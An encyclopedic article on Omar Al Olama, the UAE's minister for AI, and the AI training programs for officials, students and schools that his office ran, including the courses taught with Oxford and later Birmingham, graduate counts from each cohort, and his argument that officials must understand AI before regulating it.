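# Omar Al Olama and AI training for officials, students and schools in the United Arab Emirates

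## The AI ministry and its first training targets, 2017 to 2018

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He has held the artificial intelligence (AI) portfolio since October 2017, and the UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, calls him the world's first AI minister. Since 2018, his office has run AI courses for government employees and a yearly summer program of workshops called the AI Camp. He argues that officials must understand AI before they can govern it well.

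AI is a loose term for computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as reading an X-ray or answering a customer's question. Most of today's systems depend on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AI literacy means understanding what such systems do, and where they fail, well enough to make sound decisions about them, which requires much less knowledge than building one.

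Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced Al Olama's appointment in a series of tweets on 19 October 2017, as MEED reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces UAE government reshuffle*. Al Olama was 27. He was already managing director of the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, and had been deputy director of future development in the prime minister's office, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. MEED understood that he had also led the work on the national AI strategy. He had trained in business rather than computer science, with a bachelor's degree from the American University of Dubai and a diploma in project management.

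Al Olama's portfolio expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, during a restructuring that also merged around half of the federal authorities into other bodies, according to the Dubai Media Office's *The UAE government ministers sworn in*. In 2023 Sheikh Mohammed also made him director-general of the Prime Minister's Office. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle* shows that he kept the AI brief. He was still minister in October 2026, when Christou (2026), in *'Minimise catastrophes'*, reported his call for the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons.

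### What the minister can order

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Supreme Council, which ratifies laws, and the Cabinet is the federal executive, according to the Executive Affairs Authority's *Government in the United Arab Emirates*. Foreign affairs, defence, education, public health and communications are federal matters. The emirates keep considerable powers, and the Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries* identifies control of oil rights and revenues as the crucial one. Each emirate also has its own departments and civil servants, so "the government" in an Emirati document may mean the federal ministries, the administration of Dubai or Abu Dhabi, or all of them.

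The UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Law No. 1* sets out the powers of each federal ministry, including the Ministry of Education. On that basis, a minister for AI cannot rewrite a school syllabus or send another ministry's staff on a course without the agreement of the responsible ministry or a Cabinet decision.

Al Olama headed the Office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, or AI Office, which early press reports called a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gave the office a modest role. It was to "help broker new partnerships", support other ministries in using AI, and train people. It also paid for research into an algorithm that detects tuberculosis from X-rays. The strategy gave the office no power to compel other parts of government, and where a task belonged to someone else, the office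 assisted. For example, the Minister of State for Higher Education and Advanced Skills was responsible for improving data on workforce skills, with support from the AI Office.

Oversight of the strategy went to a separate body, the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, with representatives from every emirate. The Cabinet formed a council for AI in March 2018, according to Lexis Middle East's *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031*. Al Olama chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, so it is less separate than it looks, and the OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025) lists the AI Office as responsible for both developing the strategy and carrying it out. As chairman, he could persuade or embarrass other ministries. He also had the prime minister's public backing and, from 2023, ran the prime minister's office, which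 probably counted for more with those ministries than anything in his formal brief.

His formal position became stronger only in June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority with Al Olama as chairman. It took over the functions of the AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the new body reports directly to the Cabinet, and its tasks include proposing legislation, setting standards for data and AI, and "ensuring compliance across federal entities". The AI Office's role in 2018 included nothing equivalent to that last task. The strength of this compliance role is still unclear, and the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, in *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, could not tell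 from the announcement whether the Authority would have rulemaking, supervisory or enforcement powers. The training had begun years before the Authority was approved, and for most of the period the AI Office could offer courses and set targets but had to rely on other bodies to send people.

### The jobs argument in Objective 5

Sources give different years for the strategy. The government announced the vision in October 2017 and key elements of the plan at the World Government Summit in February 2018. The full text must date from late 2018, because it treats that summer's AI Camp as finished and the 2019 summit as still to come. The training targets therefore date from 2018. The Cabinet formally adopted the strategy on 21 April 2019, as the Government of Dubai's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019) confirms.

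Training falls under the fifth of the strategy's eight objectives, "Attract and train talent for future jobs enabled by AI". The government's reasoning started from a study that the consultancy McKinsey produced for the 2018 World Government Summit. McKinsey estimated that technology then available could automate 45% of work activities in six Middle Eastern countries, slightly below the global average of 50%. Its estimate for the UAE was around 43%. An activity is one part of a job, such as checking a form or entering data, so this does not mean that 43% of jobs would disappear. Many jobs would lose some of their activities, and some would lose nearly all of them.

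Foreigners make up most of the country's workforce, but around 70% of employed Emiratis work in the public sector, so automating government offices affects citizens disproportionately. The government expected that automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in administration, support services and government, around 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 54% of Emirati workers described their ideal future role as an administrative one, and noted that this was "a role that may not exist in the future".

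The government conceded that these predictions "could prove inaccurate", since the method relied on American job descriptions, which often differ from Emirati working practices. It added that a growing young population in the region and the dominance of work visas could change the workforce more than automation would. The estimates also predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. Clerical and administrative work is much more exposed to such systems, so the old figures are more likely too low than too high.

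Alongside this exposure, the UAE had a shortage of skills. According to the government's analysis, 40% of the workforce had good digital skills, compared with 56% in the United Kingdom, and 0.2% were AI experts. For most people, the strategy proposed better digital skills and a basic understanding of AI, which would help them make better decisions as automation entered the workplace. This is close to what people now call AI literacy, though the strategy focused on the decisions of workers in a changing economy.

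The strategy contains two numerical targets for training. The one for students was to give extra AI training each year to a third of the UAE's graduates in STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), or 2,000 people by the government's count. Al Olama had announced the plan at the February 2018 summit. The government presented it as an answer to a British goal of at least 1,000 state-supported PhD places in AI and related fields by 2025. The two are hardly comparable, because a doctorate takes years and the Emirati plan involved "specialist courses" of no stated length or level.

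The other target was to have 100% of the government's senior leadership, defined as the director-general, ministerial and senior-ministerial levels, "trained and versed in AI". More junior employees would receive training "on a more ad hoc basis". From the last quarter of 2018, the AI Office would also offer advanced courses to government employees who would then serve as AI experts, or "ambassadors", in their own organizations. To finish, each participant had to complete an applied capstone project related to his or her current job. These plans led to the AI Program, the months-long course that the AI Office taught first with the University of Oxford and later with the University of Birmingham.

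The 100% target is less exact than it sounds. Its only deadline is the strategy's general horizon of 2031. The government did not publish how many leaders it had in mind or what a minister had to do to count as "versed". It is also unclear whether the target included the emirates' own leaders. Ministers are federal, but directors-general exist at both levels. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* lists Al Olama himself as director-general of both the federal Prime Minister's Office and the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. An outsider could not have checked whether the government reached the target, and according to the OECD there has been no evaluation of the strategy.

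The training targets also did not match the jobs argument, which was about several hundred thousand people in administrative posts. The government itself called the retraining of government workers "particularly critical", yet complete coverage went to the leaders, whose jobs were the least likely to be automated, while administrative staff got the ad hoc arrangement. A training program for federal employees at large followed only in 2026. This mismatch suggests that protecting clerks from automation was not the only purpose.

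The leadership target makes more sense as a way to get government bodies to use AI. Directors-general decide what their organizations buy and which procedures they change, and an "ambassador" with a project from their own workplace is well placed to introduce the technology there. The government gave only one sentence of explanation for why officials should have their own courses. It described the public sector as "a major employer and potential user of AI" and did not mention that the public sector also writes and enforces the rules.

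The strategy also expected economic gains from adoption. Its headline figure, a potential gain of AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in economic output, assumes that every industry automates as fully as it can. The rest of the strategy therefore encouraged the same automation that threatened administrative jobs in Objective 5, and training was supposed to reconcile that objective with the rest. The government's own description of Al Olama's job also emphasises adoption. The UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025) lists raising government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors among his responsibilities, but does not list regulation.

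### Governance in Objective 8

Objective 8, "Ensure strong governance and effective regulation", would have been the natural place to justify training officials by the need to regulate AI, but its remedies don't include courses for officials. The government wrote there that the speed of AI development made governance difficult, that new uses could create risks to society, and that dependence on connected software left an economy more open to disruption.

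The strategy instead proposed reviews and meetings. The Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council would review national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, along with foreign legislation and the global risks from AI. The UAE would hold a second round of an expert discussion that had brought over 100 specialists to Dubai in February 2018, and this time a panel of ministers would hear the results. The only training mentioned in Objective 8 is a French scheme that taught ethics to technology developers, which the government cited as an example.

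One proposal came close to the argument Al Olama would make later, because it put understanding before regulation. The UAE wanted to help found an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, so that governments and companies could "better understand AI and its impact on societies" and prepare the ground for regulation. But the panel would be a standing international body of experts that informed governments from outside, and a government could receive its advice without training its own officials.

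The government also planned to learn about AI outside the classroom, by designing and running systems in its own services. It expected to gain practical experience of how they behave and to spot unintended consequences early. Pilot projects would then guide the rules, so that governance came from worked examples instead of abstract principles. This approach could support a case for training, since an official who has never seen a model fail may not recognize the failure in a pilot, but the government did not make that argument. In 2018, its stated reasons for teaching officials about AI were jobs and adoption, and readers have to infer the regulatory reason from the text.

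### A promise about schools

Al Olama's early remarks were broader than the strategy. *Laws will be in place to regulate use of AI*, a Khaleej Times article reproduced by GESS Saudi Arabia, reports that he named three priorities at the Dubai Press Club shortly after his appointment: legislation on AI, awareness and training, and attracting skilled people. He warned that the effects of AI could turn negative in the long run without a government to regulate it, and he promised "clear laws". Regulation and training were thus both in his plans from the start, though in the reported speech he did not present one as a condition of the other. In 2026 Al Tamimi & Company noted that the UAE still had no standalone federal law on AI.

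At the same session he promised that his ministry would work with the education authorities to move programming lessons on from basic coding to machine learning, with advanced AI curricula in high schools and universities. The government had already begun to teach programming from kindergarten to university, which in his view meant "the hard part is done". He said it was easier to teach a generation that already knew some programming.

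Al Olama could promise only cooperation, because he had no power to change the school curriculum, and he gave no date. A year later, Objective 5 included schools in a diagram of how training might fit together but gave no number for them. AI lessons did not reach every public school until 2025. The 2017 plan was also narrower than AI literacy implies. It treated AI as the next stage of programming, a skill for people who would build systems, and did not cover what everyone else would need to know to judge those systems.

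## Oxford and Birmingham courses for selected officials, 2018 to 2026

AI training for officials began long before AI lessons in schools. On 16 May 2018, Sheikh Mohammed attended part of the first training session of what became the AI Program, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends part of Artificial Intelligence program* (2018). The strategy promised advanced courses only from the last quarter of that year, so the AI Office was ahead of its plan. The program was intended for government employees with at least five years' experience and, in the words of Gulf News' *Vice-President reviews AI training initiative*, "a strategic vision and a passion for change". They would study AI ethics, cybersecurity and data analysis, and learn to plan and carry out AI adoption in government bodies.

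### Four cohorts with Oxford

The AI Office worked with Kellogg College, a graduate college of the University of Oxford. Oxford's colleges do not award degrees, so "trained at Oxford" here means taking a professional course with Oxford academics. Kellogg fellows directed and taught the course, and the college's president, Jonathan Michie, attended the first graduations.

Al Olama had also signed a three-year memorandum with Roger Michel, founder of the Oxford Centre for Future Design. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence MoU to train Emiratis at Oxford University* (2018) describes plans for three training programs for government employees, leaders and students. The two men signed the memorandum at the university, but it is unclear how the centre was related to the university or whether the AI Program came out of the memorandum.

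The first cohort graduated in April 2019. Emirates 24|7 reported 94 graduates, all Emiratis, and Sheikh Mohammed honoured them at a ceremony in May (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid honours first batch of Artificial Intelligence Programme*, 2019). Their course had taken almost a year, which fits the "one-year AI training programme" in the UAE Government's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence*. Later cohorts seem to have had a shorter course, as Middle East AI News' *Third cohort completes AI training* refers to three months.

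The second cohort had 84 graduates and held its ceremony remotely during the pandemic. According to GCC Business News, its topics included governance and "legislation and systems related to AI". No other description of the Oxford years refers to law as clearly.

By the fourth cohort, the course was less focused on the civil service. Executives from the airline Emirates, the telecommunications group e& and Dubai's electricity and water utility congratulated the 60 graduates in a press release on Zawya. Participants followed either a technical or an entrepreneurship track, and the lecturers included the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and Philip Howard, a professor of internet studies. The top capstone project came from Emirates Global Aluminium and predicted, days ahead, whether a machine in its plant would fail.

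Oxford does not appear to have published its own account of these four cohorts. The closest source is a Kellogg College advertisement for a one-week summer course in August 2024, which "builds on the highly successful and acclaimed Kellogg College Artificial Intelligence Programme". The advertisement does not mention the UAE. Almost everything known about the Oxford years therefore comes from the Emirati government, usually from press releases about graduations.

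### The course under Birmingham

In 2024 the University of Birmingham replaced Oxford as the partner for the fifth cohort. Neither the AI Office nor the universities seem to have explained the change. Birmingham had opened a new campus in Dubai in 2022, which made it a convenient host, and the AI Office wanted more teaching on generative AI.

The teaching staff changed little when Birmingham replaced Oxford as the course's partner. The main changes were the name on the certificate and the emphasis on generative AI. The AI Office runs the course under the name of the National Program for Artificial Intelligence, whose 2024 guide for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Program*, lists five lecturers. Only one of them, Kashif Rajpoot, worked at Birmingham. Nigel Mehdi and Robert Collins taught at Oxford, David Johnson was a visiting fellow at Kellogg College, Oxford, and Farah Shamout, an Oxford-trained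 engineer at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, had taught on the program since the first cohort. Mehdi has directed the course since 2018, according to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Nigel Mehdi*, and now also holds an honorary chair at Birmingham's Dubai campus.

The 2024 course had five one-week modules, spread from May to September so that participants could return to their jobs in between. The first four took place in Dubai and covered, in order, an introduction to AI and generative AI, data strategies for machine learning, how generative models work, and their applications. The last module, on putting such systems into practice, took place in the UK. The course included 25 days of classes, enough for a serious introduction but much less than a degree.

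The guide describes the compulsory capstone project in one place as "an individual effort by each participant" and in another as teamwork. Participants seem to have worked in teams, because the fifth cohort presented 27 projects and had far more than 27 members. The project had to use generative AI and aim for "real world" delivery.

The fee was AED 81,000 (about $22,000), before 5% tax and travel to the UK. It is unclear whether employers usually paid it. At that price, a class of 70 would cost about AED 5.7 million, so extending this format to the whole civil service would have been expensive. The guide also advertises virtual classrooms for at least 100,000 students, although the course takes fewer than 100 people at a time.

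Applicants needed five years' work experience, fluent English and a bachelor's degree in engineering, science, mathematics, IT or a field related to AI. They also had to be at least partly responsible for managing projects or adopting technology at work. The AI Office reduced the experience requirement to three years for 2025 but kept the technical degree and the fee, according to that year's Arabic guide, the National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *برنامج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

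Separately from the AI Program, Oxford's Saïd Business School developed a free online course with UNESCO and the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG). The course takes about 12 hours and requires no technical background. MBRSG launched it in February 2026 (MBRSG, 2026).

### Ten objectives and a regulator's work

The 2024 guide sets out ten learning objectives, some of which would help any official who deals with AI. Participants learn what AI is and study the theory of data mining and the statistics behind machine learning. They practise collecting and analysing data, and learn to interpret information about AI systems and explain the systems' limitations to others.

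The remaining objectives mostly concern adopting AI. Participants learn to plan strategically for adoption, analyse how AI techniques apply in government and industry, and write an action plan for their own organization. One objective covers the security and ethical risks "connected with AI adoption and the implementation of large ...", the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These objectives do not include drafting laws, inspecting companies or enforcing rules.

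The AI Program covers only part of what a regulator's work requires. If a hospital wants to use an AI system that reads X-rays, a manager there has to ask whether the system works on the hospital's patients, whether their data is safe and whether staff will use the system properly. The program seems well designed for that manager. A health regulator has to decide what evidence every hospital must provide before using such a system, who is liable for a missed tumour, and what happens to a hospital that ignores the rules. Like the manager, the regulator needs to know how the system can fail, but the regulator also needs legal and investigative skills that are not among the program's ten objectives.

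The list of objectives is only a summary, and lecturers may discuss law as part of ethical risk. A focus on regulation would also be strange for a course whose students include airline engineers and ambulance managers. Some graduates do work for regulators. Asian Lite's *UAE Advances AI Leadership* (2025) describes a panel at which Ahmed Al Hawqani, chief AI officer of the General Civil Aviation Authority, talked about his experience in the program. The Authority regulates aviation in the UAE, so his technical training could inform its rules, but a chief AI officer's job is usually to bring AI into the organization.

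### How many people graduated

Official figures for the number of graduates conflict. Gulf News' *Artificial Intelligence is our future, coding our language, UAE minister tells graduates* gave a total of 420 after the fourth cohort, apparently by adding that cohort's 60 graduates to "more than 360 experts" from the first three. The press release also gives the "more than 360" figure. But the 2024 guide, published after all four Oxford cohorts had finished, gives 307. When the fifth cohort began, Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *National Programme for AI Launches 5th Cohort* put the number of earlier graduates at "more than 300".

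The lower figure is much more plausible. Three of the four Oxford cohorts have direct counts (94, 84 and 60), which leaves 69 for the third if the total was 307. In December 2021 Sheikh Mohammed honoured "more than 240" graduates. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid honours 240 graduates of ‘Artificial Intelligence Programme’* (2021) attributes them to the second and third cohorts, but then the third alone would have had over 150 graduates, and the total after four would have been almost 400. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid honours 240 AI programme graduates* (2021) gives the same number without assigning it to particular cohorts. The number was probably a running total for the first three cohorts, which add up to 247 on the lower count.

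The origin of the 360 figure is unknown. Counting the first cohort twice would give only about 340. The press release refers to people the program had "trained", so the figure may include some who never graduated, but that is a guess.

The totals from 2024 onwards are consistent. The Arabic guide puts the total at 376 graduates in 2025, which implies 69 for the fifth cohort. The sixth cohort started with 77 participants, and if all of them finished, the total would be 453. In August 2026 the AI Office claimed "more than 450", according to Aletihad's *Registration opens for seventh cohort of UAE Artificial Intelligence Programme* (2026).

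| Cohort | Partner | Graduates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxford | 94 | Official count |
| 2 | Oxford | 84 | Press report of the ceremony |
| 3 | Oxford | 69 | 307 minus the other three Oxford cohorts |
| 4 | Oxford | 60 | Press release |
| 5 | Birmingham | 69 | 376 minus 307 |
| 6 | Birmingham | 77 | Participants at the start |
| Total | | 453 | |

Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid honours graduates of Federal Artificial Intelligence Programme* (2025) puts the cohort that graduated that April at "over 100 participants", but its running total of "more than 370" implies a cohort of about 69. Perhaps some participants did not finish.

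Counts of the graduates' employers are inconsistent. The government counted 90 federal and local bodies in 2021, but the 2024 guide gives 41 and the 2025 guide more than 60. The total is cumulative, so it cannot have fallen after 2021 unless the AI Office changed its definition of a government body. Women make up about 46% of all graduates in both guides.

Even by the highest of these totals, the AI Program produced only about 450 graduates in eight years. It trains specialists for individual organizations, whereas the 2026 program is for 80,000 federal employees.

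### Senior leaders and chief AI officers

The AI Program suits the strategy's plan to train "ambassadors" who would introduce AI in their own organizations, but it is poorly suited to the 2018 target of training all senior leaders. Directors-general can rarely spend five separate weeks in class, and many have degrees in law, business or public administration, which do not meet the printed degree requirement. Al Olama, whose office offers the course, has a business degree and would not have met the requirement either.

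The government often says that graduates "hold leadership roles", but this could mean anything from a team leader to a minister. It does not seem to have published a breakdown by rank, or a count of the ministers and directors-general who have had AI training. Such a count is possible, since the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a separate institution in Abu Dhabi, reports the seniority of students on its 16-week executive course. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence honours 37 graduates* puts 68% of the fifth cohort at the level of chief executive, chief financial officer or similar, or higher. According to the office's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes new cohort*, the course had more than 200 graduates by the start of the sixth cohort, which included undersecretaries, who are senior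 ministry officials. So some of the leaders in the 2018 target have probably learned about AI on a course that Al Olama's office did not run.

The AI Office offered something closer to executive training in June 2025, a two-week course for chief AI officers at Birmingham's Dubai campus. The Cabinet had recently approved the role of chief AI officer in federal ministries and other government bodies. According to Aletihad's *UAE Government launches Chief AI Officers’ Training Programme* (2025), the government had already chosen the officers for their ability to keep up with changing technology and readiness to bring AI into government operations. Dubai had appointed 22 chief AI officers of its own in 2024, as Global Government Forum's *United Arab Emirates launches training programme for chief AI officers* (2025) notes, but the new course was for the federal ones. The government did not announce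 how many attended.

Mehdi also directs this course. It covers machine learning, generative AI, big data and the economics of AI, with examples from health, energy and cybersecurity. Its published description mentions governance models and "ethical, regulatory, and technical considerations related to AI implementation", which the ten objectives of the AI Program do not. The words "related to AI implementation" suggest that the officers learn about regulation mainly as something to consider when they introduce a system. That is still useful, since a chief AI officer who knows the rules can stop a bad project early.

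The seventh cohort, which runs from September 2026 to January 2027, is the first in which the AI Office explicitly made room for people without a technical background. The Technical Track, for developers and engineers with advanced AI expertise, covers programming and model development. The Professional Track, for "leaders, strategists, and non-technical professionals", covers strategic uses of AI, governance, planning for adoption and how to assess technology vendors. Vendor assessment may be the most valuable of these to a director-general, who is much more likely to buy an AI system than to build one. The announcement did not give the new entry rules, so it is unclear whether the degree requirement still applies to the Professional Track.

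The seventh cohort also concentrates on agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with limited human direction, because the federal National Agentic AI Project aims to move half of government operations and services to such systems within two years. Participants will study how to build and govern these systems. Governance matters even in departments that don't write rules for others, because an official who approves a system has to decide what it may do without a person's permission.

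### What graduates did afterwards

Neither the AI Office nor its university partners appear to have published an evaluation of what graduates did after the course. The government's main evidence that the course works is graduates' careers. Aletihad's *Artificial Intelligence Programme launches 6th cohort in partnership with University of Birmingham* (2025) repeats the official statement that graduates hold leadership roles, including chief AI officer. This is probably true, and the 2025 panel included chief AI officers from two ministries and the aviation authority. But the course selects experienced people who already lead change at work, and many of them would have been promoted without it. To separate the effect of the training from that of selection, the AI Office would have to compare graduates with similar officials who did not attend.

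The capstone projects could provide better evidence. The fifth cohort's projects included tools for people with hearing impairments, ways to improve university success rates, and a system to detect crimes on social media. The AI Office has described the projects at graduation, when they were plans or prototypes, but does not seem to have reported how many were put into use or whether they worked well.

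In 2021, Middle East AI News suggested a modest standard for the course. It accepted that nobody becomes an AI expert in three months, but hoped that graduates would at least stop being "bystanders - or worse, obstacles" when their organizations introduced new technology. The course may well meet that standard, which would help adoption. But good training should also produce some officials who ask awkward questions about new systems, and they can look like obstacles too.

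## The argument that officials must understand AI before they regulate it, 2023 to 2026

The 2018 strategy justified courses for officials on the grounds of jobs and AI adoption. By late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Al Olama was also arguing that officials needed to understand AI before they regulated it. He made his fullest case in *I Was the First AI Minister in History*, an essay TIME published on 19 January 2024. It opens with a 2017 meeting at which a senior official from another government told him that appointing someone so young to regulate a "hypothetical technology" proved that the UAE had too much time and too many resources on its hands.

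Al Olama argues in the essay that governments usually tighten their rules after disasters. They revised nuclear safety guidelines after Chernobyl, and standardized the language of air traffic control after two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife in 1977. He says the first AI disaster could be far larger, so "we cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it". He thinks ordinary lawmaking is too slow to regulate AI and single countries are too small, so he wants rules that governments can change quickly and agree on internationally. He praises Elon Musk for warning about AI while also building it, and writes that governments should do something similar, which requires "dispelling the danger of ignorance around AI in government".

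Beyond that phrase, Al Olama says little in the essay about what officials know. He doesn't mention courses and goes straight on to what the rules should contain. Two months earlier, at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi, he had called for a discussion of how to "upskill professionals within governments" so that they could regulate effectively, according to Hetzner (2023), in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*.

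The best-known version of the argument is a GZERO Media headline, *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*, on an essay about a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The panel met on 18 January 2024, the day before the essay appeared, according to GZERO Media's *Making AI Work for the World*. The headline is in GZERO's words, and the essay paraphrases Al Olama's view that officials needed an education in AI before countries could work together on rules. In the one sentence it quotes from him, he makes the milder complaint that "certain players" were "approaching this with ignorance".

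Taken together, his remarks from these years amount to an argument in four steps:

1. Officials who do not understand a technology tend to restrict it or neglect it.
2. Both mistakes are costly.
3. AI has to be governed one use at a time, so officials in many ministries need to understand it.
4. Training can give them that understanding.

### The printing press and other evidence

At Gitex, a technology fair in Dubai, Al Olama complained that "too often bureaucrats, if they don't understand something, restrict it", the journalist Kathy Gibson reported. He had been minister for about six years at the time, so the speech dates from late 2023.

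His main example is the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on the printing press. In the version he told at the Fortune conference, calligraphers asked the sultan to protect their jobs, and religious scholars warned that people would print false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers then admitted, "We actually do not know what this technology is going to do." They proposed to ban it, watch what happened to other societies, and reconsider. "The Middle East banned it for 200 years," Al Olama said. Hetzner supplied the date of 1515 and the sultan's name, Selim I, in the article.

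Ottoman sultans probably never banned printing. The historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the rumour of bans by two sultans to early modern Europe. Ottomans took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it the standard account. According to Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, the early evidence was a single European traveller's report, and Schwartz concluded from the surviving official documents that no sultan had issued such a ban. She thought the story lasted because it suited both Europeans who believed in Eastern inferiority and Egyptian nationalists who wanted credit for a new era that began with print. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to print, because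 this assumes that printing had to change their society as it had changed Europe's.

Al Olama was therefore repeating a very common story, which is based on a real delay. Jewish printers worked in the empire early on, but the first official Turkish press opened in Istanbul only in 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. The sultan's decree of that year listed as many as ten benefits of printing, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Slow adoption without a ban is a poor example of overregulation. It could have had several causes, probably including a large and skilled manuscript trade that already supplied readers with books.

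Research also gives a different account of the calligraphers and scholars. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes how religious scholars edited and corrected printed books while calligraphers worked on their appearance. Tensions arose mostly because these groups wanted a larger part in printing. In 1727 the empire's chief religious authority did exclude whole subjects from the new press, including Islamic law and theology. He also assigned three scholars to check the printed books for accuracy and a fourth to oversee proofreading. This was a serious restriction, but it came from people who knew books well and applied only to some uses. It looks more like the regulation Al Olama recommends for AI than like a ban imposed out of ignorance.

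Even as he tells it, the story only partly supports his argument. The advisers acted from ignorance, but the calligraphers understood what the press would do to their income, so teaching them about printing would not have changed their minds. For workers in the calligraphers' position today, Al Olama proposed "reskill, retool, and retire", meaning a different job, better tools for the present one, or early retirement for people too old to retrain. That is a sensible response to job losses, but it does not address what officials know.

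Al Olama's example of neglect is social media. He said in October 2024 that it had been a problem since 2007 or 2008 and that governments were only now discussing solutions (Alomar, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). If decision-makers are aware of what is happening around them, he added, "they'll be able to take the right decisions". Ignorance may explain the first years of that delay, but it explains the later ones less well. By the end of the 2010s, legislators had heard plenty of evidence about social media, and many still did not act. Some worried about free speech, others listened to the companies, and the evidence of harm was disputed.

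Someone can understand AI and still want to restrict it. Cabral recalls in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a warning in May 2023 that AI could lead to human extinction. An official might also leave a good course wanting stricter rules for some systems. If the purpose of training is better decisions, Al Olama should count that result as a success.

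At Davos, Al Olama proposed more content about AI's benefits to counter its image from science fiction, according to GZERO Media. A course built on that idea would help officials who are too afraid of AI, but not those who trust it too much.

He accepts in principle that both mistakes matter. Governments should neither "go into a cocoon" nor be "blinded by the optimism", he told Al-Monitor in November 2023. But how much harm each mistake does depends on what the AI is used for. A ministry that wrongly blocks a chatbot for licence renewals can allow it a year later. At Gitex, Al Olama said that his worst fear was biotechnology, where someone might create an invisible threat that spreads before anyone catches it, and that AI could help people do this. A government that wrongly allowed such a use could not reverse the mistake. The same official may need to be permissive about licence renewals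 and very strict about biology, and a general attitude for or against regulation is little help with either.

### One use at a time

"You can't govern AI. It is impossible," Al Olama said in October 2023. According to Cabral, he reasoned that AI is not one tool, and that a self-driving car needs very different rules from a large language model or a system that interprets images. He told Al-Monitor that regulating everything with the word AI in it was "a non-starter".

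This is his best reason for training people outside the AI Office. Transport officials already know how accidents happen, and health officials know how hospitals work. Teaching them about AI is probably easier than teaching a central AI team about every other field.

Some risks come from the model itself rather than from any one use. The same language model can help a teacher, a bank clerk and someone planning an attack, but each ministry sees only the uses in its own field. Specialists therefore have to examine the model, while most officials would need only enough AI literacy to notice a problem and know whom to ask. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority could employ these specialists for the whole federal government. Outside experts can also help. The UN now has an independent scientific panel on AI, much like the one the UAE proposed in 2018, and its first report was due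 at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to the newspaper Al Bayan (July 2026).

In the TIME essay, Al Olama also asks for "universal basic laws for AI", modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He imagines an AI with two critically ill patients and the means to treat only one. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to allow harm, and Al Olama concludes that the AI would leave the choice to a human. That does not follow from the law, because the AI allows harm to one patient whichever it treats, and may allow harm to both if it waits for a human. Leaving such choices to people would require a separate rule, which may be a good one.

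The universal laws need not conflict with regulating AI by use, because Al Olama describes them as "scaffolding" for more specific legislation. Officials would need their knowledge of AI mainly to write the specific laws. He dislikes "thousand-page policy documents", but a health official who has learned the many ways a diagnostic system can fail may well ask for longer rules.

### Knowledge and incentives

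Al Olama's essay contains no evidence that training improves officials' decisions, and the careers of the AI Program's graduates are no substitute for it.

If the AI Office had more qualified applicants than places on its course, it could test the claim by choosing among them by lot. Some months after the course, it would give all the applicants, including those not selected, the same proposals for AI systems, some sound and some with hidden faults. Researchers would count the faults each group missed and the sound systems it rejected. Good training should reduce both numbers. If the graduates simply approved more of everything, the course would have made them more enthusiastic about AI without improving their judgment.

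Well-informed officials can also regulate badly because of their incentives. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The UAE government has a large commercial interest in AI. In October 2026 the chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, presented AI as a chance for the country to export intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Al Olama is responsible for both AI and the digital economy. At Gitex he urged governments to "think more like entrepreneurs" and described ideal regulation as "government-led, private sector-driven, and multilateral sector-endorsed", although he added that the aim was quality of life, not maximum profit.

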